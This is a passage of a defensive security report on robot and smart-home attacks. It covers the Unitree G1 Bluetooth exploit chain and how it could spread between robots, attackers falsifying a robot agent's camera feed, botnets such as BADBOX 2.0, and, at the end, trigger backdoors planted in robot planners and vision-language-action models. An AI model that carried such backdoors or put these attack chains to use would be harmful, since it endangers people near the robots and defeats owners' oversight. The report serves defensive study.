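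The Bluetooth attack took more steps. Each of these robots had its own key, which it would send to a nearby phone only in encrypted form. Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service required a valid Unitree account but didn't check whether that account owned the robot. Anyone with a free account could therefore get the key to a stranger's robot. DJI and SharkNinja had made a similar mistake with their brokers.

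| Weakness | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|
| The robot answered set-up requests without Bluetooth pairing | The robot's key, still encrypted |
| The cloud service didn't check ownership | The key in usable form |
| The Wi-Fi set-up script mishandled its input | A robot that joined the attacker's Wi-Fi |
| The chatbot's upload service saved files anywhere | Information about the robot's memory |
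| The Bluetooth program could write past the end of its memory | Root access |

Most of these weaknesses look minor on their own. A robot can safely give out an encrypted key as long as nobody else can decrypt it, and a memory error is hard to exploit without knowing the program's memory layout. An engineer who reviewed only the robot might have approved the key exchange because the missing check was on a server.

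VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 out of 10. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) says the attack worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but Laflamme's evidence covers only the EDU edition. Unitree sells the ordinary G1 as a separate model, and nobody has confirmed that it has the same flaws.

### Why the attack can spread

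Root access includes control of the robot's Bluetooth radio, so a hacked robot can search for others nearby and attack them in the same way. Each of those can then attack more robots. Security researchers call such an attack wormable. It needs a flaw that works without any action by the owner, and enough vulnerable robots within range of each other.

An outbreak grows while each hacked robot infects more than one other robot on average. If a hacked robot comes within range of *n* vulnerable robots and the attack works with probability *p*, it infects an average of *n × p* of them. With five robots in range and a 60% success rate, it infects three. The outbreak runs out of targets once every robot in the building is infected. To spread it further, someone has to carry or drive an infected robot to another site, or the attacker can walk it there. AHA! describes a case in which a criminal takes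 over a police robot during a siege and walks it back towards the others.

There is little evidence of these attacks spreading between robots. Makris and Finisterre said that UniPwn could do so, but the proof of concept Makris described to IEEE Spectrum only rebooted a robot. Laflamme did get a hacked G1 to attack a second G1 in the same room. That shows a robot-to-robot attack is possible, but not how well it would work in a warehouse with thirty robots, metal shelves and different firmware versions. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly argues that UniPwn's spread would depend on how operators configure and update their robots.

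UniPwn was more dangerous than UniBLEed in this respect because a robot infected through it already had the key to every other robot, so nobody could stop the spread from a central point. UniBLEed needed Unitree's cloud to decrypt each new target's key, so Unitree stopped the spread for every robot at once when it added the ownership check.

### A safe model on a hacked robot

If an AI agent runs a G1 in a warehouse, an attacker with root access can bypass its model, even if the model refuses every request that could hurt someone. According to Xakep, the computer that Laflamme took over controls the robot's motors, camera and speaker, so an attacker can send movement commands straight to the legs while the model is idle or busy with something else.

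The attacker could also leave the agent in charge and falsify what it sees. If the camera feed shows an empty aisle, the agent could reasonably decide to walk forward even though a person is standing there. Laflamme, whom Paganini quotes, says root access would also allow other attacks, such as replacing the onboard AI models, tampering with the perception and movement software, and disabling collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The reports describe no test in which he ran a robot into anything.

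An attacker with root access to a robot's main computer can switch off any guardrails that run there, including those that check an agent's plan. Limits on force and speed therefore have to be enforced somewhere that root access doesn't reach. For example, each motor could have its own small controller that caps both, with firmware that the main computer can't rewrite. A lower speed cap would make collisions less dangerous, because halving the top speed cuts the energy of a collision at that speed to a quarter.

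An independent off switch is harder to design for a legged robot than for a vacuum. Sabouri notes that four-legged robots adjust their balance between 100 and 1,000 times a second, and that a delay of 50 milliseconds on a staircase can make one fall. Having the robot crouch before it shuts down is gentler than just cutting the power, but it relies on the balancing software, which the attacker may control. So people still need a switch that cuts the power whatever the computer does, and they need to stay far enough away that the robot won't fall on them.

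A hacked robot can also run an AI agent for the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed a security-testing agent on a G1, which they had also found sending data to outside servers. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud, but the researchers did not carry them out, for ethical reasons. The test shows that a G1 has enough computing power to run such an agent, but not that the attacks would have worked. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which develops the agent and recommends AI-powered defences of this kind.

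### The Vision 60's open control page

Ghost Robotics has a similar problem with its Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory of 27 July, describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control system without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger the emergency stop. Someone with a modified app could join a live session without the operator noticing. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

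The Wi-Fi password was thus the main thing stopping a stranger from controlling the robot's legs. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had reported the previous October that an older app, version 0.27.2, contained Wi-Fi credentials. It also described a critical flaw that let an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet, because the robot's communication protocol had neither encryption nor authentication. INCIBE doesn't say whether the newer app still contains the credentials.

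An emergency stop should be easy to reach. On most factory machines a false alarm only causes a delay, but a stranger's stop command could make a robot fall if it is halfway up a staircase. A button on the robot's body avoids this risk because only someone standing beside the robot can press it, but an operator 200 metres away can't reach it. That operator needs a remote stop that requires authentication and uses a connection an intruder can't easily block.

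Both advisories state that no solution has been reported, and in December Modern Robotics & A.I. still quoted that wording for the 2026 flaws. Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of the flaws without telling INCIBE, but owners can't rely on that. They should at least change the Wi-Fi password and keep other people and devices off the robot's network.

### What Unitree has repaired

| Flaws | First report to Unitree | Publication | State of repair |
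|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | 14 May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | Still open in updates checked on 7 October 2025 |
| Go2 flaws | 29 October 2025 | 26 February 2026 | App route closed in 1.1.13, message route likely to remain in EDU |
| UniBLEed | About May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Cloud check added in July 2026, firmware fix reported but unverified |

It is unclear when, or whether, Unitree fully fixed UniPwn. The company said on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* repeated a Tech Times report that independent researchers had documented no public patch. However, INCIBE's list for the G1 ends at version 1.4.4, and the robots in Laflamme's study, which ran version 1.4.5 or later, had individual keys. Unitree has therefore probably replaced the shared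 key on at least the G1 EDU, but this doesn't show whether it has done so on the H1 or B2.

The cloud ownership check for UniBLEed protected owners without requiring them to do anything. It doesn't help if an attacker obtained a robot's key before July, since The Hacker News reports that the attack still worked for anyone who already had the key. Those robots also need the firmware fix.

The Hacker News found no verified version with a fix on 28 August, and Xakep wrote on 2 September that it wasn't clear whether patches had reached users. Modern Robotics & A.I. later cited Laflamme as saying that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't tested it himself. G1 EDU owners should install it, but shouldn't yet assume that it fixes the problem.

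### Patching and disclosure when the machine can move

Updating a robot takes more care than updating a phone, because a faulty update to the robot's balance or collision software could injure someone. A careful owner therefore tests the robot before letting it near people again, and safety rules can require such checks. Mayoral-Vilches's *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) quotes Universal Robots' instruction that if anyone changes a safety parameter, the whole robot counts as new and needs a fresh safety approval. The rule makes sense for safety, but it gives factories a reason to put off security updates.

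Manufacturers can reduce the conflict by separating network software from the software that moves the robot. Both Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots exploited the Wi-Fi set-up program, which doesn't require control of the legs. If that program ran with few privileges and were updated separately, Unitree could repair it without changing anything that affects walking.

A patch may also fail to clean a robot that an attacker already controls. Makris warned that an attacker's software could steal data and block new firmware without the owner knowing. The owner would then have to reinstall everything from a trusted copy. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a separate weakness that could let someone alter Unitree's update files.

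Until a fix arrives, Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network, though he adds that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". Turning off Bluetooth is the more useful step, because UniBLEed made the robot leave its own network and join the attacker's, so isolating the first network wouldn't have stopped it. Owners who can't turn off Bluetooth can power the robot down when nobody is using it.

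Makris and Finisterre had a strong case for going public with UniPwn. They had waited four months, and Unitree had told them a fix might take years and then stopped replying. They had also tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Go2, and got no answer. But Makris had already posted the shared keys on X in July, when owners couldn't change them. A public warning to turn off Bluetooth, without the keys or working code, would have given owners the information they needed and attackers less help.

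The disclosure of UniBLEed went better. Laflamme published his findings after Unitree had closed the cloud route, and the company paid him a bounty. Paganini reports that it was $5,000, while a later account by Modern Robotics & A.I. gives $6,700. Unitree had opened a formal channel for reporting flaws in November 2025. Laflamme praises its security team as prompt and respectful but thinks it needs more people.

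*Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of three consumer robots with the same main title as the earlier G1 paper, calls for more such channels, especially among East Asian manufacturers, because AI tools now find flaws faster than companies process them. A channel also has to keep reports secret until the patch is ready. Laflamme's confidential report on the Go2 reached a researcher at a Chinese security lab, who posted the link on X in November 2025, more than three months before the patch. Laflamme believes it was an honest mistake, and the researcher took the post down when asked.

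## Matter device attestation and secure boot

The owner of a hacked Unitree robot may have to reinstall its software from a trusted copy, but the robot cannot tell a trusted copy from a forged one because of the format of Unitree's update files. AHA! described this flaw in its February 2026 advisory on CVE-2026-1442. Better-designed devices check who made their software before running it. Some can also prove to a controller that they are genuine, and Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, requires this proof when a device joins a home.

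### Why a checksum can't show who made an update

Unitree encrypts its update files and adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. The robot repeats the calculation, and if the download damaged the file, the two numbers differ. But the calculation uses no secret, so anyone can do it. If an update contains the line "maximum speed: 1 m/s", a forger can change the 1 to a 3 and replace the old checksum with one calculated from the altered file, and the robot's own calculation will match. Unitree used MD5, an old function with known weaknesses, but a newer function would allow the same forgery.

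The encryption should have stopped the forger from altering the file, but Unitree chose a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Every robot has to decrypt its updates, so every robot contains what a forger needs to make an update. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, found the necessary values in the robot's software. According to AHA!, the robot can't determine whether a file was made by Unitree, an attacker or a hobbyist.

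A digital signature solves this with two different keys:

signature = Sign(private key, fingerprint of the update)

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, fingerprint of the update, signature)

The maker keeps the private key and puts only the public key in the robot, so someone who takes the robot apart can check signatures but not make them. The shared keys proposed for the Imperial College home are acceptable because both copies stay on the owner's machines, whereas Unitree's key went out to every customer.

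AHA! recommends signing updates and estimates the severity of the flaw at 7.8 out of 10. An altered update could replace a robot's whole operating system or add a back door that survives later updates. AHA! knew of no public method for installing such an update without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker would first need another way into the robot. AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to researchers. Unitree had opened a formal reporting channel three months earlier, so AHA! could at least have tried it.

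### Secure boot, one program at a time

A signature on an update protects the device only during installation. An intruder with root access can alter the stored software afterwards. Secure boot therefore repeats the check every time the device starts:

1. The processor runs a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. The chip also holds a fingerprint of the maker's public key, often in fuses that the factory can set only once.
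2. This program checks the signature on the bootloader, the first program that the maker can update, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The bootloader checks the core of the operating system in the same way.
4. In a thorough design, the operating system then checks the programs that control the motors, cameras and network.

If an attacker replaces any of these programs, the check on it fails, and the device refuses to start or loads a clean copy. But if a program starts the next one without checking it, everything from that point on is unprotected.

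Some products ship with secure boot disabled. GCVE's *GHSA-7g8x-j62m-326m* (2025) lists an AI computer from the surveillance camera maker Flock Safety that shipped this way, so an attacker could install modified firmware.

A bootloader also has to read a file before it can check the signature, and the code that reads it can have flaws. The Hacker News' *Six New U-Boot Flaws Could Let Malicious Images Crash Devices* (2026) describes such flaws in U-Boot, a bootloader used in home routers and smart cameras. Researchers at the security company Binarly found that a malformed file could crash a device and, in two cases, run an attacker's code before the signature check. Most of the vulnerable code dated from 2013. An attacker usually needs physical access or high privileges to put the file on the device, but can sometimes deliver it remotely through the device's own update process. U-Boot's developers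 merged the fixes in June 2026, too late for the July release, and each manufacturer still had to build them into its own firmware.

### Old software with a valid signature

A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the software it covers. An attacker can therefore install an old, genuine version and exploit a flaw that the maker fixed years ago.

On ordinary PCs, Microsoft signs small programs called shims, which let computers start Linux with secure boot on. The computer checks the shim, the shim checks a larger bootloader, and that bootloader checks the Linux kernel. Researchers at the security company ESET found 11 old shims, including one from software for Finland's school-leaving exams, that attackers could use to get around these checks. According to Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI* (2026), the attack also worked on computers that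 had never used the old software, because the attacker could bring a copy.

The certificate used to verify the shims expired on 27 June 2026, but secure boot does not reject software when a certificate expires. Microsoft had to add the 11 shims to a blocklist, which it did on 9 June. A blocklist stops only the bad versions that somebody has found, and only on computers that have received the updated list.

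A company that makes the whole device can block firmware downgrades with a simpler method, a version counter that only goes up. Suppose version 7 of a robot's firmware fixes a Bluetooth flaw. Once version 7 is running, the robot raises its counter to 7 and will no longer start version 6, even though its signature is still valid. But if version 7 makes the robot unsteady on stairs, the owner can't go back to version 6. A careful maker therefore waits until a release has proved stable before raising the counter.

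### Keeping a key from the person who holds the device

Secure boot needs only a public key, which anyone can safely read. A device that has to prove its identity needs a private key of its own, which it must keep from anyone who owns, borrows or steals the device. SharkNinja's vacuums failed to do this, which let a researcher copy a certificate from one and use it to command another.

The usual protection is a secure element, which is either a separate chip or an isolated part of the processor that stores the key. Other software can have it sign data but can't read the key. Better versions detect abnormal voltage, temperature or light and erase the key or shut down. Makers call this tamper resistance because it makes an attack harder but not impossible.

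Very few known robot flaws involve physical access, which may weaken the case for spending money to protect against it. But if all the machines share a key, as with UniPwn, an attacker may need to open only one of them. Giving every device its own key therefore matters more than an expensive chip.

### What Matter checks when a device joins

The Connectivity Standards Alliance, a trade group of device makers and technology companies, publishes the Matter standard. A certified device leaves the factory with a private key and a Device Attestation Certificate, which contains the matching public key and identifies the maker and the product. An intermediate authority for the maker signs that certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate authority's certificate.

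When a resident adds a new lock, the controller, usually a phone or hub, works through the following steps:

1. It uses the set-up code supplied with the lock to open an encrypted connection.
2. It asks for the lock's certificates and sends a fresh random number.
3. The lock signs its reply, which includes the random number, with its private key.
4. The controller checks that signature with the public key in the lock's certificate. It then checks the lock's certificate against the intermediate one, and the intermediate one against its list of approved root authorities.
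5. It checks a declaration, signed by the Alliance, that this type of product is certified, and compares the maker and product in the declaration with those in the certificate.
6. If everything matches, it gives the lock a new certificate for use in that home.

A counterfeiter can copy a device's certificate, which is public, but can't sign the random number with the certificate alone. The random number also prevents replays.

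The Alliance's Distributed Compliance Ledger, a shared database with copies on many servers, lists approved root authorities, certified products and their software versions. A controller can look up a model there instead of relying on the manufacturer's claims.

Makers also need a way to withdraw a certificate if somebody steals its key. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4.2* describes a standard method, in which a controller checks a list of revoked certificates and can warn the resident or block the device. Until somebody notices the theft, however, a counterfeit lock with the stolen key passes every step of attestation.

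### Changes in Matter 1.6

The latest version, Matter 1.6, came out in June 2026. It splits the revocation list into parts that the authorities can update separately, because a single list gets unwieldy as the number of devices grows. The proof itself stays the same, but the change is useful because a revocation helps only if it reaches controllers.

Matter 1.6 also lets a phone complete the whole set-up over NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. With earlier versions, a phone could read the set-up code over NFC but still needed Bluetooth to finish. NFC works over a few centimetres, so a stranger on the other side of a wall can't take part. This limit would have helped protect the Unitree robots, whose Bluetooth set-up was open to anyone nearby. Smoke alarms can now also report when somebody has removed them from the ceiling, a simple form of tamper detection that needs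 no cryptography.

According to Privacy Guides' *Connectivity Standards Alliance Releases Matter 1.6 and Product Security 1.1 Specifications* (2026), the Alliance released Product Security 1.1, a separate specification, at about the same time as Matter 1.6. It sets baseline security requirements for certified products and now has two levels of assessment. Manufacturers add new Matter features on their own schedules, so a lock bought this winter may have none of version 1.6's new features.

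### Proving which software is running

Matter's device attestation proves where a device came from, but not that it still runs the maker's software. If someone replaces a lock's firmware, the lock still has its private key, and the new firmware can use the secure element to sign the controller's random number. The lock therefore still passes attestation.

Proof of the current software requires measured boot. Before each program starts, the device calculates the program's fingerprint and mixes it into a running record:

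new record = H(old record + H(next program))

Here H is a function that turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the plus sign means joining the two values end to end. A change to any program changes the final record, and later software can't restore the right value because it can only add to the record. In remote attestation, the device uses a protected key to sign the record and a random number from the controller. The controller then compares the record with the expected value for that firmware version.

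Measured boot lets another machine detect altered software on a device and act on the result, for example by refusing to pass an agent's commands to an altered lock. Unlike secure boot, it doesn't stop the altered software from running. Matter has an optional field for firmware information, but a device can join a network without it. Widespread use of these checks would take a lot of work, because someone has to publish the correct measurement for every version of every product, and a hub in an ordinary home may serve devices from a dozen makers.

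The record also covers only what the device loaded at start-up. The UniBLEed attack took over a program that was already running, so a robot with perfect measured boot would still have reported genuine software. Restarting the robot would remove code that existed only in memory, but the attacker could return through the same flaw. Neither check would detect malicious software that the maker had signed, which is a risk with devices infected before sale.

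### Attacks on the checks themselves

Someone with physical access to a device can interfere with its hardware while it checks a signature. In a fault attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example by dropping its supply voltage, so that the processor skips an instruction. If that instruction would have stopped the device after a failed check, altered software starts anyway. The attacker has to open the device and find the right moment, which often takes thousands of attempts. Hobbyists can afford the equipment for voltage attacks, but attacks that use a laser usually require a laboratory.

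Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* explains why a single fault could be enough to make TROPIC01, a secure chip, accept a forged update. The chip's maker signs only the first message of an update, which fixes the contents of all the later ones. This design is normally sound, but if a laser pulse makes the chip accept a forged first message, the rest of the forged update will match it.

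Another physical attack exploits the time between checking a program and running it. Some cheap devices run code directly from a separate memory chip, so the code the processor reads may differ from the code that passed the check. ONEKEY's *Making TOCTOU Great again* shows that an attacker can use this to bypass secure boot.

The root of trust may also have a flaw built in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* describes an attack on the first program that some older iPhones run when they start. The attacker needs physical access to the phone and a small microcontroller board that costs a few dollars. Apple can't fully correct the flaw with an update because nobody can rewrite that program. The attack does not directly compromise the separate part of the chip that protects keys, which is a good reason to keep key storage apart from the boot process.

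A similar problem arises if a signature method becomes unsafe. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned of discoveries by AI companies that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. If the threat extends to the signatures that devices check, attackers could forge the maker's signature on updates. A lock whose read-only program supports only the old method could not switch to a new one.

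### The flaw in Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founding companies and data-centre chips as the target. The design is therefore more likely to protect a server that runs an agent's model than the lock the agent controls. Caliptra measures the software a chip loads and signs reports about that software, so a mistake in Caliptra can undermine both secure boot and attestation.

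Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) describes tests of Claude models on known logic bugs and a search for new ones. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), one of the models, while reviewing source code, found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let the root of trust run firmware it had not verified.

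Help Net Security gives no reference number, but its description closely matches the flaw in *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Caliptra checked new firmware in one area of memory and then loaded it from there, without confirming that this was the protected area set aside for updates. Compromised firmware elsewhere on the chip could therefore specify an area that it could still write to, and replace the new firmware after the check. Caliptra's attestation still reported the fingerprint of the firmware it had checked, so a remote controller would have received a correctly signed report about firmware that had been replaced.

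The entry rates the flaw 5.6 out of 10, mainly because the attacker must already control other privileged firmware on the same chip. That seems low to anyone who relies on attestation, since one of its purposes is to detect an attacker with that much control. A second flaw could have made it easier to gain that control. OSV's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes a mistake that let firmware for a neighbouring controller avoid Caliptra's check during an update. Both flaws affect components numbered 2.1.0, so an attacker might have been able to combine them, though neither entry reports that anyone did.

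Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists version 2.1.2 of the start-up code as unaffected. That code is read-only in a finished chip, so the fix helps only chips made with the new version.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes an audit of Caliptra version 0.9 that Microsoft paid for. The 2026 flaw affects a mode of the later 2.x design, so the auditors could not have found it. A root of trust needs a new audit whenever its design changes substantially.

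AI models may make such reviews cheaper. In Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 without hints. Part of that gain may come from memory, because the newest models could recall many of the older bugs. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. Attackers can run the same kind of search, and they don't need to open a chip first because Caliptra's code is open source.

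### A genuine lock and a misled agent

A lock that passes all of these checks will still open for a misled agent, because the agent's command is valid. Signed messages can't stop a misled agent for the same reason.

The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes one change that does address the command itself, a suggestion feature for thermostats. A controller can propose one of the thermostat's presets for a limited time instead of ordering a temperature. The thermostat compares the proposal with the resident's preferences and recent changes, and sends back a reason if it declines. For example, if the resident has just turned the heating up by hand, the thermostat can disregard an agent's request a moment later to turn it down.

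This is an improvement because part of the decision is made by a device that doesn't process calendar invitations. It protects the home only if the agent can't also send direct commands, and it suits a thermostat much better than a lock, which has no range of comfortable settings to compare.

Another new feature, Joint Fabric, could let an attacker do more damage. It lets several controllers manage one shared network and makes every device on it available to all of them, which is convenient in a household that uses two brands of assistant. But if one of the controllers is an agent, an attacker who misleads it may reach devices that the resident set up with another controller. A resident who wants an agent to handle only the lights should keep it out of a shared network that includes the front door lock.

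### Owners who are locked out

Defences against a thief also restrict the owner, since both have physical access to the device. AHA! says hobbyists as well as attackers could use the Unitree flaw to rewrite a robot's software, and signed updates would block both. If the maker goes bankrupt or ends support, nobody can legitimately replace the software on a locked robot, and its remaining flaws become permanent. A maker can also use certificates to make a machine reject a working spare part from another company.

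Locked devices also hinder independent research. The researcher who exposed the Shark flaw first had to get into his own vacuum, and Laflamme used an older security hole to study the Go2. Stronger locks might have made them give up, leaving the faulty permissions on SharkNinja's servers for an attacker with more money and patience to find.

Defenders of locked devices reply that people other than the owner also handle a robot. A former partner, a previous owner or a repair shop could install software that spies on the household, and the buyer of a second-hand robot couldn't easily detect it. Defenders can also argue that research doesn't require every device to be open, because a maker can lend researchers unlocked units or publish its code. Oxide, a computer company, publishes everything it writes and holds that all critical software should be open to inspection. Most makers of household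 robots don't publish all their code, and a company that chooses which researchers get unlocked units can exclude its critics.

Owners could instead have a supervised way to install their own software. Linux computers already offer something similar. The Hacker News' *11 Old Microsoft-Signed Linux UEFI Shims Could Let Attackers Bypass Secure Boot* (2026) describes the Machine Owner Key, which lets people authorise their own drivers while secure boot stays on. It adds some risk, because the old shims could ignore the list of blocked owner keys. A robot could install the owner's software only after someone presses a button inside the case and the stored maps and passwords are erased. It could then show a permanent notice that its software has changed. Attestation would let a hub distinguish the owner's software from the maker's.

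For a vacuum, that arrangement would give owners nearly everything they ask for at little risk to anyone else. A heavy walking robot also endangers visitors and passers-by who had no say in the change. Its maker could open the main computer to the owner, keep the speed and force limits locked in the separate motor controllers, and publish instructions for replacing a worn motor.

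## BADBOX 2.0 and the supply chain of devices, models and add-ons

Secure boot can't protect a device whose maker signed software that already contained malware. This problem has affected cheap Android devices on a large scale. BADBOX 2.0 is a botnet, a group of infected devices that criminals control remotely, and many of its devices carried the malware before anyone bought them.

### How the malware got in

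The original research, HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2025), describes streaming boxes, tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems with a backdoor, a hidden way to control a device without its owner's permission. Some devices left the supplier with the backdoor installed. Others downloaded it from the criminals' server when the owner first switched them on. Owners also downloaded it from unofficial app stores, where more than 200 apps contained it.

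The third route often wasn't the owner's mistake. Some products required their owners to download infected apps during set-up, according to the FBI's public notice *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025).

The infected apps worked as described, so owners had no reason to suspect them. A screen-casting app, for example, did cast the screen. One part of the malware prevented its removal, and another downloaded more programs. Some of these programs clicked on hidden advertisements, and others turned the device into a residential proxy, which sends a stranger's internet traffic through a household's connection so that it seems to come from there.

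HUMAN found that the criminals could run any code on the devices. A streaming box has no dangerous actuator, but an attacker with the same access to a heater or a robot could operate it.

### One million devices or ten million

The published counts differ by a factor of ten.

| Source | Date of count | Count |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN | January 2025 | More than 1 million devices |
| HUMAN, including related malware | March 2025 | About 3.5 million internet addresses |
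| FBI | June 2025 | "Millions" of devices |
| Google | April 2025 | More than 10 million devices |

Google published its figure in *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (July 2025), but Red Hot Cyber dates the count to April. The botnet is unlikely to have grown tenfold in three months, so Google probably counted more kinds of malware than HUMAN did.

HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) gives some support for this. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, had taken over several of the addresses that infected devices contacted for instructions. Nearly 500,000 BADBOX 2.0 devices then contacted Shadowserver. Adding two versions of the related Vo1d malware raised the total to 3.5 million internet addresses. The number of addresses can differ from the number of devices, because all the devices in a home usually share one address, and a provider may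 give the same home several addresses in a month.

In its *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York accepted Google's figure of ten million devices. This adds little independent support, because Google applied under seal and without the 25 unidentified defendants present. There is good evidence for at least a million devices, but ten million is Google's own claim, and a large number helped its case.

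### Why a password or an update could not have prevented it

The BADBOX 2.0 backdoor was part of the device's own software and had high privileges from the start, so its operators never had to log in and a password could not keep them out.

The FBI's notice advises owners to keep firmware up to date. This is sensible in general, because updates can fix an honest maker's mistakes, but it doesn't help against malware that arrived in the firmware. If the supplier is the source of the malware, the new version can contain it too.

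The notice's warning signs are more useful. They include a device that requires its owner to turn off Google Play Protect (Android's malware scanner) and a generic box that promises free access to paid channels. These signs help a buyer who notices them before the device has been on the home network for long. After that, the owner can do little except unplug it.

### From the court order to Kimwolf

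The court issued a temporary order on 30 May 2025, seven weeks before Google announced the case. The later injunction ordered the defendants to stop and allowed Google to ask hosting companies to block a list of internet domains. Blocking those domains cuts the criminals off from the devices that rely on them but doesn't remove the backdoor, so a box can become dangerous again if it connects to a new server.

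The FBI and Google were still looking for the operators of BADBOX 2.0 in January 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The article also describes a screenshot suggesting that the people behind Kimwolf, a rival botnet, had gained access to BADBOX 2.0's control panel. The screenshot came from a former associate of the Kimwolf group, who is not an ideal source, but KrebsOnSecurity linked email addresses in it to domains that HUMAN had already tied to BADBOX 2.0. If the screenshot is genuine, owners of boxes infected by BADBOX 2.0 were also at risk from the people behind Kimwolf.

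Kimwolf is also more relevant to a home run by an agent. It infected more than 2 million devices and spread by sending commands through residential proxies to other devices on the same home network, many of which accepted commands without a login. An infected TV box can therefore give an attacker access to the home network from behind the router meant to block outsiders.

The Imperial College home would have had some protection, because machines could reach its broker only through an encrypted tunnel that a TV box could not have used. In a home whose broker accepts messages from anything on the Wi-Fi, the box could send "unlock" to the front door.

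### A certified box with a backdoor

The case for buying Google-certified devices is weaker than BADBOX 2.0 suggested. The devices in BADBOX 2.0 lacked certification, but some of the more than 1.3 million set-top boxes in XCPE, a botnet that Google and its partners shut down in late October 2026, were certified.

Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* says "with high confidence" that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, built the backdoor deliberately and sold access to criminals. Google tests devices before certifying them, but Videostrong's malicious code loaded only after the first start-up. If an owner deleted the code, the box reinstalled it from a copy in its firmware at the next restart.

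The operators sent commands through an MQTT broker, as smart home systems do. They could take live screenshots and type on the device, according to iTnews' *Chinese Videostrong botnet hit Android TV boxes in Australia*. On a box with a home-control app, this access might let them operate the lights or the lock as the owner.

Brand names were little help to buyers either. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the security company Synthient found the same malware in boxes that another Chinese company sold under the name MECOOL. Google also found it in telehealth devices and karaoke machines.

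Google has banned Videostrong from making certified devices and says it has changed its tests. Google estimates that the operation also cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices by taking down servers belonging to Videostrong's customers. These devices are a different group from the 10 million in the BADBOX 2.0 lawsuit, although the two groups may overlap.

### What a Unitree G1 sends to outside servers

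A manufacturer can keep access to a device without hiding malware in it. In September 2025, researchers studied the outside connections of a Unitree G1, the humanoid robot that Laflamme later took over by Bluetooth. They describe the results in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) and the shorter *Cybersecurity AI*.

Within five seconds of starting, the robot connected to two outside servers, which are in China's network infrastructure, according to the longer study. It then sent a status report every five minutes. The researchers read the data on the robot just before it was encrypted and found that the reports covered the robot's physical state and operation.

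The researchers found that the robot's microphones fed a continuous stream into its internal message system, and that its camera software included tools for streaming to Amazon's cloud. They did not measure any sound or video leaving the robot, but inferred from these findings that it could be used to spy on its surroundings. The shorter paper states that their limited inspection couldn't confirm this.

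That is a fair description of a capability, but both papers claim more. The longer one calls the robots "mobile surveillance systems", and the shorter one refers to "covert surveillance". Many products contain streaming software for features that the owner has to switch on, such as remote viewing. A longer recording of the robot's traffic could have tested the claim without breaking the encryption, because continuous video at the camera's resolution would usually take hundreds of megabytes an hour, far more than a short status report every five minutes.

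The status reports could have an innocent purpose, such as diagnosing worn joints, but Unitree should still tell owners about them and let owners opt out. A second connection, used by the update program, deserves more attention because the longer study found that it could also receive commands. Anyone who controls the server at the other end may be able to change what the robot does, even if the robot never sends out a picture.

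### Hidden triggers in models that move robots

The AI model is harder to inspect for backdoors than the firmware, because a backdoor in a model is spread across millions or billions of learned numbers that have no meaning individually. In ordinary software, a backdoor is a piece of code that a patient expert can find and read.

Al Nahian and colleagues planted trigger words in robot planners, which then wrote harmful plans almost every time a trigger appeared. Vision-language-action models have the same weakness, and their trigger can be something the camera sees. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls the training and first teaches the model to represent scenes with the trigger differently from all others, then teaches it to move wrongly only in those scenes. The attack succeeded in nearly 100% of trials and barely affected normal performance.

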